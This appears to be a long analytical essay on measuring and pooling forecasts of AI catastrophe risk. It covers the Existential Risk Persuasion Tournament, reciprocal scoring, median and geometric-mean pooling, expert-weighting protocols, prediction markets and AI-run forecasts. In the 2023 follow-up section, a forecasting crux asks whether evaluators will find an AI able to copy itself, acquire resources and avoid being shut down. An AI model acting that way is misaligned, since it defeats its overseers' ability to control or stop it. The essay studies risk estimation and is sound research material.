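No randomized study has shown that a named person's number moves expert estimates of AI risk. It probably does, since anchors and visible answers have often moved estimates in other experiments. But researchers who have thought about AI for years may barely react to Hubinger's figure, or may already have taken it into account.

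The experiment would be simple to run and wouldn't require deceiving anyone, because prominent researchers do disagree. One random group of experts could read Hinton's public estimate of 10–20% before giving their own, a second could read LeCun's view that the risk is lower than that of nuclear war, and a third could read neither. A fourth could read Hinton's reasons without his number, which would separate the effect of the number from the effect of the argument. If experts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, about 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% in one group and 5% in another. The 2023 ESPAI had more than enough participants for this.

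## Debate with incentives: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was designed to get both independent estimates and the benefits of discussion. Participants recorded private estimates before they saw anyone else's, then debated them from June to October 2022, with money on offer for accurate short-run forecasts and useful arguments. The tournament kept the estimates from before and after the debate to measure how far it moved participants, many of whom had already thought hard about the risks.

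### Four stages

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people to write explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction". About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements about who counted as an expert.

The tournament had 169 participants, but the Forecasting Research Institute's pages give different splits between superforecasters and experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while an institute post about the biological risks reverses the two numbers. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger remembered 80 to 100 experts and about 100 superforecasters, which fits the post's split slightly better.

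The organizers spent about six months writing definitions, including three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The participants then went through four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing other participants' answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from several fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
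3. The organizers merged these into mixed teams, which did the same.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

At every stage, participants gave written reasons as well as numbers, and by the end they had written more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions.

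For the short-run questions, the organizers put grant money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule (the Brier score is one), under which people expect their best score when they state what they really believe. They also paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. In the second stage, everyone's teammates came from their own camp, so these votes may have rewarded arguments that appealed to that camp rather than the other, such as an explanation that superforecasters find useful but AI researchers don't.

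Accuracy was harder to reward on questions about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe extinction as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and a promise of $10 in 2100 is little incentive. So on each long-run question, the organizers asked participants for their own estimate, one prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and another of what the experts in the field would say. Participants earned money if these predictions were close, but received no accuracy payment for their own estimates.

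Participants were not paid for the accuracy of the tournament's well-known figures, including the final 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. The XPT rewarded accuracy only on short-run forecasts, so those rewards are not a reason to trust the extinction figures.

### Paying people to predict each other

Paying people for predicting another group's forecasts is called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions that nobody can settle in time, or ever. In their model, a forecaster wants to be close to the truth and also wants the prize for being close to the other forecasters' average. If α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize, her best answer is

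[α × (her own estimate) + π × (the average she expects from the others)] / (α + π)

If a forecaster thinks the others are well informed and unbiased, she expects their average to match her own estimate, so she can report it honestly and still expect to do well. If she believes 10% but expects the others to say 2%, and the prize matters three times as much to her as reporting her true belief, her best answer is (10% + 3 × 2%) / 4, or 4%. A bigger prize would bring it closer to 2%. The method therefore rewards forecasters for guessing the conventional answer when they don't trust the judgement of the group they are predicting. As an extreme example, Karger told Rodriguez that someone paid to predict what a random New Yorker thinks about a complex topic might just say 50%.

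A group can also settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and any of these wins if all three choose it. The paper's solution is to include someone the others know to be conscientious, say Anna, and to assume that everyone who does the work will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too, to match her. That assumption is reasonable for next month's oil price but much less so for AI risk, where the XPT's participants worked for months and the two groups' medians still differed eightfold.

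Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other side doesn't know. The paper recommends large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But searching won't turn up a confidential result from inside an AI company, so an employee who knows one would do better to ignore it.

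Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. A randomly chosen third competed for prizes for accuracy, and another third for prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters. The rest, the control group, had an equal chance of a prize regardless of their performance. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for those paid to match the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, people paid to match the panel did slightly worse than those paid for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61).

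This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort. It doesn't show what happens when the panel is biased, because the superforecasters' forecasts were accurate, more so than any other group's in the study. Nobody knows whether the panel's forecasts about extinction are accurate.

A second study was more like the XPT. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 US policies or bundles of policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths. Each person earned more for matching the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). Of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though their answers differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average.

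The same forecasters also predicted total US deaths. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A reciprocal score can't penalize a mistake like this if both teams make it.

### What four months of argument changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results concluded that few people changed their minds, including the most active participants. The medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100 did move, however:

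| | Private first estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the groups fell from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger told Rodriguez that the convergence was statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent. He didn't put much weight on that, because "a lot of other stuff was going on". News about AI during those months could also have changed people's forecasts.

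Dropout may also have contributed. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In an invented example, 45 of 100 experts say 3% and 55 say 6%, so the median is 6%. If 20 of the first group and 31 of the second leave, 25 people remain at 3% and 24 at 6%, and the median falls to 3% without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left would mostly not have changed their estimates anyway, so he considers dropout a big problem for measuring persuasion but a small one for the final figures. Even if he is right about their estimates, their leaving could still have moved the median, as in the example.

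In the experiments with visible answers, strangers estimating the number of murders or the heights of buildings moved towards each other's answers within minutes. The XPT's participants saw each other's estimates for months and, surprisingly, mostly changed their own very little. Conformity therefore seems to be weaker among people with settled views, and a famous researcher's estimate of "more than 10%" would probably not change their estimates much either. But some participants had been influenced before the tournament. Karger recalls an expert who based forecasts on Toby Ord's book about existential risk. A superforecaster replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs", and the two made no further progress.

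The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They may also understand the subject better, which would be a reason to favor the lower estimates, but the same result could arise if participants assumed that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues report in their journal article on the tournament that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

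Suppose everyone's prediction of the superforecasters' median falls halfway, in log-odds, between the correct 0.38% and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 20% would predict 3%, and someone whose own estimate is 0.01% would predict 0.06%. The two errors are similar as ratios (eight times too high and six times too low), but the first is 2.6 percentage points and the second only 0.3. If the organizers scored predictions by squared error, as they had in the COVID-19 study, the first person's penalty would be nearly 70 times the second's. People with low estimates would then tend to score better even if nobody had any special insight.

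### Why the two sides stayed apart

The experts and the superforecasters gave virtually the same chance of extinction by 2100 from non-human causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. General pessimism therefore does not fully explain the experts' higher estimates for other risks.

The two groups also disagreed little about how capable AI would become. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed more about its effects. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

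Recruitment may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report that another reader quoted under the announcement. Effective altruists have worried about AI for years, so many of the experts may have formed their views from the same books and friends. Such settled views would also be hard to change.

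But the 42% covers experts in every field, and people who study human extinction are likely to meet effective altruists whatever they conclude. The experts' estimates also differed from the movement's best-known numbers. Ord's guesses for the next century were 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI and 0.1% for one from nuclear war. The XPT's experts gave 3% and 0.55% for extinction. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so their nuclear estimate is well above Ord's. The organizers could show how much recruitment mattered by splitting the AI experts' answers by whether they had attended a meetup.

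The reader who pointed out the dropout rates also suspected a subtler selection effect. Superforecasters already think of themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but spending four months on one is unusual for an expert. The experts who agreed may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader proposed giving all participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group.

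Participants complained about the discussions. One spent around 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. To this participant, other people's notes seemed hastily written, and the team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had never changed their mind in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up calls. Karger, who read the discussions as an administrator, thought some exchanges were excellent but compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

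A third participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The design could have encouraged this, since people spent the second stage with their own side before they met the other. Randomly choosing half of the teams to be mixed from the start would have tested the idea. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. Four months of shared arguments should have brought ideal reasoners closer together. The result makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. As support, the article cites the strongest believers in AI risk, whose forecasts were extreme only for the distant future. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only in the 2040s would make similar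 forecasts.

### The 2023 follow-up

If weak engagement was the problem, a smaller group with more time for one subject should do better. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried experts. The organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the two groups' medians don't show how common either view is.

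The participants worked for eight weeks, with video calls as well as written discussion. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report these medians for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
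| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate caused little of this already small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The study concludes that misunderstanding probably did not cause the groups' disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed this, noting that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out that group's first argument, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

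The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

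There is a mathematical reason why this number is so small. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux question, a consistent person's present estimate is

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

So people can't expect the answer to raise or lower their own estimate on average. If two people also agree on P(C), the expected gap between their estimates is at least as large after the answer as before. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely "yes" is, and the camps had few such short-run disagreements.

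The two groups did disagree about METR's tests. The sceptics put the chance of dangerous findings at only about 1%, and said such findings would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without such findings. Most of the expected narrowing between the groups must come from this change in the worried group, since even dangerous findings would move the sceptics by less than one percentage point.

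A crux that scores only 5% can still change someone's estimate considerably. Rosenberg and colleagues compare each crux with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe happens. A crux with a 20% chance of a "yes" that would cut someone's estimate from 25% to 6.2%, and a "no" that would raise it to 29.7%, is only 5–10% as informative as the oracle. At least half of the people in each group had a crux that informative. The study considered the cruxes one at a time, so several answers pointing the same way by 2030 could have a larger effect. People may also misjudge what would change their minds.

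Another highly informative crux for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of opinion among trusted colleagues would suggest that new evidence had appeared. This is sensible for any one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, their answers will contain fewer independent judgements than there are people.

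### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the organizers asked about the next 1,000 years. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome from AI, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The sceptics had put the danger by 2100 at about 1 in 800.

Besides covering a longer period, the new question included more outcomes. It covered extinction caused by an AI deliberately, by accident or through misuse by people, but also a halving of the population and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The sceptics may think such low well-being is far more likely than extinction. The answer form may also have raised their estimates, since listing several bad outcomes separately tends to raise their total. If the form had offered these five outcomes and a sixth for everything else, and people had given a fifth of the weight in their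 answers to an equal split among the six and the rest to their actual beliefs, a sceptic who believed the five bad outcomes had a total probability of 17% would have answered 30%.

Still, time probably accounts for much of the difference. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years would mean a risk of about 2% before 2100, roughly 20 times the probability the sceptics gave to an existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore expect most of the danger to come later, or most of it to fall short of extinction and collapse.

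The sceptics didn't find their own figures comforting either. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If that view is common, months spent arguing over the numbers may matter less than they seem to. Karger suggests it might be better to ask such groups which policies they support.

### The first 38 answers

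By mid-2025 the organizers could score 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

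Both groups badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. They also gave low probabilities to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
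|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The product of the probabilities in each column is about 65 times as large for the experts as for the superforecasters. That ratio would be strong evidence for the experts' judgement only if the four results were independent. Faster progress in language models lies behind all of them, so they amount to little more than one surprise.

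The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The two groups tied overall, but in both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

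Neither group forecast especially well. The typical participant did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made these rules hard to beat. The participants were still far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Yet the public's estimate for extinction from AI had fallen between the two groups' medians, so people can evidently give similar estimates without being similarly skilled at forecasting.

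Short-run accuracy has so far not shown whose long-run estimates to trust, although the organizers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy scores covered only 38 questions, many of them about subjects other than AI, so this check could easily have missed a modest relationship. The two camps also made similar short-run forecasts, so there was little difference in accuracy to find between them.

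The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The question has the same weakness as a panel vote, since forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as AI progress, but the organizers will be able to score it.

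## Combining independent estimates: pooling rules, platforms, markets and AI forecasters

The XPT's organizers summarized each group's forecasts by their median. A different pooling rule would have produced a different figure from the same answers. Suppose five people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe separately and say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is 5%, the mean is 23.2%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 6.1%.

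### What each pooling rule assumes

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five people is right but has no idea which. The 90% estimate then has a one-in-five chance of being right, which alone adds 18 percentage points to the mean. Whatever the outcome, the mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the five people's scores.

To find the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability p to odds o = p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together and take the nth root, where n is the number of people:

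O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. The fifth root of their product is 0.0654, and 0.0654 / 1.0654 is 6.1%. (Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would give 3.9% for a catastrophe and 59.6% for no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%.)

This rule's main attraction is that it handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too, and the pooled probability rises from 6.1% to 11.6%. With the mean, the result depends on whether the group pools its estimates before or after updating on the discovery. Doubling all five people's odds raises their mean to 28.0%, but doubling the odds implied by the old mean gives 37.7%.

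However, the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to tiny answers. If the lowest answer were one in a million instead of 0.1%, the pooled figure would fall from 6.1% to 1.6%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The arithmetic mean would barely change in either case. This sensitivity is a serious weakness for estimating extinction risk, since the college graduates' tiny answers seemed to depend on the unit and the examples they were given.

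The median avoids this weakness, and it gives an equivalent result whether the answers are expressed as percentages or odds. But it ignores most of the information in the answers. It would still be 5% if the two highest answers were 6% and 7% instead of 20% and 90%.

A single forecaster can face the same choice between averaging methods. In the forecasting group Samotsvety's (2024) notes on possible precursors of existential risk, one forecaster described oscillating between 0.2% and 20%, and wondered about taking the geometric mean, which would be about 2%. The arithmetic mean would be 10.1%.

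Tests on questions with known answers don't settle which pooling rule is best for estimates of AI catastrophe. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many rules on three collections of such questions, one of them about whether published social science findings would replicate. Most performed very similarly, and most did better than the simple mean or the median. But the rules can give very different results only when the individual estimates are far apart. For answers of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the mean and median are both 40% and the geometric mean of odds is 39%. The choice of rule matters far more for AI catastrophe, where the highest estimate can be hundreds of times the lowest.

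### Pushing the answer away from 50%

Any of these averages can be too cautious if people hold different pieces of evidence. Two forecasters might both start at 50%. Each then finds a separate clue that is four times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't, so each says 80%. Someone with both clues would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%.

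Extremising corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremised odds = Oᵃ

With a = 2, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, the correct answer in this example.

The Good Judgment Project used extremising when it won a four-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, with about 500 questions on world events. Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* reports that the project's best forecasts came from small teams of superforecasters. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with good records who updated often, then extremised the result according to how diverse the forecasters were. The best of these forecasts beat the combined forecast of everyone in the project by about 10%. Part of that gain came from picking better forecasters, so the 10% doesn't show how much extremising adds.

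Applying the same method to extinction could push the estimate in the wrong direction. Squaring the odds of the five people's 6.1% gives 0.43%. That would be reasonable if they had all started near 50% and separately found reasons to go lower. But if two people started at 1% and each found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 5%, someone with both pieces of evidence would reach 21.5%, while squaring the odds of 5% gives 0.28%. Extremising should move an estimate away from where people started, and people disagree about where that is for AI catastrophe. If everyone has read the same books, they also have little separate evidence to combine, and extremising only exaggerates the evidence they share.

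### Weighting people by tested performance

An organizer can give more weight to people who have done well on a test. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke. Experts first answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the experts give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they see a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

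Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high figure. The model calculates the probability that such an expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much as the real expert did. This probability is 97% for an expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1, and 0.09% for an overconfident expert with counts of 4, 6, 5 and 5. Each expert's weight is this probability multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. The overconfident expert will have almost no influence unless their second score is enormously higher than the other expert's.

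*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 73 studies which showed that performance weights can improve group judgements. But Hanea and colleagues point out that all of this evidence concerns measurable quantities, such as a price or a number of cases. For the probabilities of events, organizers would need many more seed questions to measure performance reliably. They often leave these extra questions out because long questionnaires exhaust the experts.

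Writing seed questions also reduces the number of experts who can take part. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes an exercise on the spread of an oyster parasite. Two international specialists helped write its 15 seed questions and so could not take part, which left a group of 18.

The choice of seed questions could largely determine whose estimate of extinction risk from AI gets the most weight. In the XPT, questions about AI progress would have given more weight to the experts, and questions about climate technology would have given more to the superforecasters. Anyone using this method should therefore choose and publish the seed questions before seeing the extinction estimates.

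Hanea and colleagues tried to replace seed questions with signs of good judgement, such as the quality of people's reasoning or their willingness to change their minds. Researchers could also record these signs in a study of extinction. But the evidence that they predict accuracy comes from ordinary questions, so using them assumes that the same habits help with unprecedented events.

### Private answers before discussion

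IDEA, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", is a protocol designed to get the benefits of discussion without pressure to agree. Each participant researches the question and privately records the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion of why the event might and might not happen. Participants answer again privately, and the organizers combine these second answers with a formula. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol, participants seek a shared understanding of the terms but not a consensus about the answer.

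Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 future measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, including coral bleaching and turtle strandings. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups. The pooled group judgements were almost always more accurate than individual ones. Discussion improved both, partly by clearing up questions that people had read differently. Such clarification might be the protocol's greatest benefit for AI risk, where two people can argue without realising that one means extinction and the other means losing control of the economy.

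*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* adds that the protocol did well against prediction markets in early studies, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports accurate predictions of which research findings would replicate. Both the reef study and the peer-review article come from people who helped develop IDEA, so tests by others would be valuable.

The last step still requires a pooling rule. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes two for experts who give ranges. One averages the low values and, separately, the high values. The other treats each range as a probability curve and mixes the curves, which may perform better, though the evidence is mixed. If one expert expects AI to surpass people at every task between 2028 and 2032, and another expects it between 2060 and 2080, averaging gives a range from 2044 to 2056, when neither expects it to happen.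 A mixture keeps both periods, so readers can see that the experts disagree.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also starts with private judgements, but after the discussion the group tries to agree on a single probability curve that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to everyone. Experts are expected to take each other's reasons seriously, and the group produces one answer with an explanation. However, seniority and fatigue can influence the last step. The XPT's two camps were still far apart after four months, so if they agreed on a curve in an afternoon, they would probably be doing so more out of politeness than because they had been persuaded.

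Researchers mostly don't know how much these choices affect accuracy. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* collected the available methods, ran its own experiments, and found that the recommendations for almost every choice lacked empirical evidence. Recording answers privately before discussion is at least a safe choice, because it lets researchers measure what the discussion changed.

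### Whether skill carries over to unprecedented events

A forecaster with an excellent record on elections may know no more than anyone else about extinction. To check calibration at low probabilities, researchers can collect questions on which someone gave a small chance and count how many of the events happened. They need a great many questions:

| How often such events really happen | Chance that 100 independent questions show none | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
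|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.8% | 99 |
| 1% | 36.6% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | About 3 million |

If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 100 events and none of them happens, the record looks perfect. But there would still be more than a one-in-three chance of that record if the right figure were 1%, ten times as high. The table is calculated as if the questions were independent. In practice, one war or technical breakthrough can decide a dozen of them at once, so a real set of 100 questions is less informative than the table indicates.

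Long time horizons are another problem. Paal describes a Norwegian defence tournament in which 1,375 people answered 240 questions over three years. The questions were about events 521 days ahead on average, four times as far as the Good Judgment Project's, and the best 2% of forecasters still stood out by a similar margin. This is encouraging, but 521 days is short compared with the decades until 2100. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts' judgements about events more than five years ahead were close to random guesses.

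Skill at forecasting other subjects may also fail to carry over to AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters saw a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and that AI solved one within months.

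If LEAP's conditional estimates are right, a forecaster who wrongly expects slow AI progress will understate the risk from AI by 2100 about fivefold. That error is large, but much smaller than the 170-fold gap between the worried and sceptical groups in the institute's 2023 study.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments shouldn't rely on these forecasts at all. The objection is strong against any policy that depends on whether the risk is 2% or 6%, but weaker against a policy that would be worthwhile at either figure. A government that ignores the forecasts also still has to decide how much to spend on prevention.

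Nuclear engineers reduce their dependence on overall guesses by breaking an accident into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each and combining the estimates. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that this is harder for AI because the method assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, and general-purpose AI operates in settings too open-ended for that. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

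### Platforms that show the crowd's figure

Forecasting platforms let thousands of people estimate probabilities and revise them for years. On Metaculus, the group estimate is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. This estimate works well on ordinary questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the community's Brier score was 0.084 on 568 such questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25.

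Recency weighting makes sense for an election, where the latest forecasters have seen the latest polls. Questions about extinction by 2100 rarely get such decisive news, so the rule mainly gives extra weight to whoever forecast last. Metaculus hides the community's figure for a while after some questions open, but later forecasters can see it before they answer, so their estimates are no longer independent. A long-running question will have many of these later forecasters. On a prediction market, the crowd's figure is the price, so it is always visible.

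Figures from these platforms are hard to interpret without their dates and definitions. Samotsvety's notes from October 2024 cite a 25% chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, an undated LessWrong post, gives the same 25% for a Metaculus question that uses those thresholds and requires the AI to act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. This is surprisingly high compared with LEAP, whose experts' answers in mid-2026 imply about a 16% chance by 2031, and 31% by 2035, of an event that needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The two groups answered at different times, so neither has contradicted itself, but the narrower and more severe event should not look this likely if both are well calibrated.

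The same post lists markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, for AI disasters of increasing size before 2029. Only the market on 100,000 deaths had more than 15 traders, and it had 28. One determined person can move the price in a market that small.

### Bets nobody can collect

Prediction markets work because people with better information can profit by correcting the price. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins and costs 40 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is 60% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes up the price.

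A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner except as something to resell, because nobody will be alive to collect. A person who puts the risk at 30% therefore gains nothing by bidding the price up to 30 cents. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, is worth less than $1 today even to a trader who is certain of survival, because the money arrives later. When savings earn 4% a year, $1 at the end of 2030 is worth about 85.5 cents at the end of 2026. Traders won't pay more than that, so the market price could imply a 14.5% chance of extinction even if every trader thought it was zero. With a deadline of 2100, it could imply 94.5%. Paying interest on stakes can reduce this distortion, but it doesn't give people a reason to hold the extinction contract until it pays out.

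Platforms that award points have a similar problem. Metaculus can score a question about human extinction only if humanity survives, in which case the correct answer is "no". A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore answer close to 0%, whatever they believe.

To bet on human survival, a sceptic can pay a worried person now and be repaid a larger sum later if everyone is still alive. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. The level of risk these terms imply depends on the interest rate the worried person would otherwise pay. Someone who could borrow at 3% above inflation would gain from the bet only if the risk is at least 27%, but someone who would otherwise pay 5.5% could take it as an ordinary loan without believing there is any risk.

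Disasters milder than extinction are easier to bet on. If a tenth of humanity died, most traders would survive to collect their winnings, although the money might have lost much of its value.

### AI systems as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk estimates made entirely by AI systems. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The group estimate is the unweighted median.

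The launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), compares the results with LEAP's, whose questions were similar but not identical:

| Event that kills at least 10% of humanity | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
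| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The LEAP figures here are not conditional on any particular pace of AI progress. As expected, the 5% by 2100 falls between the experts' estimates for slow and rapid progress.

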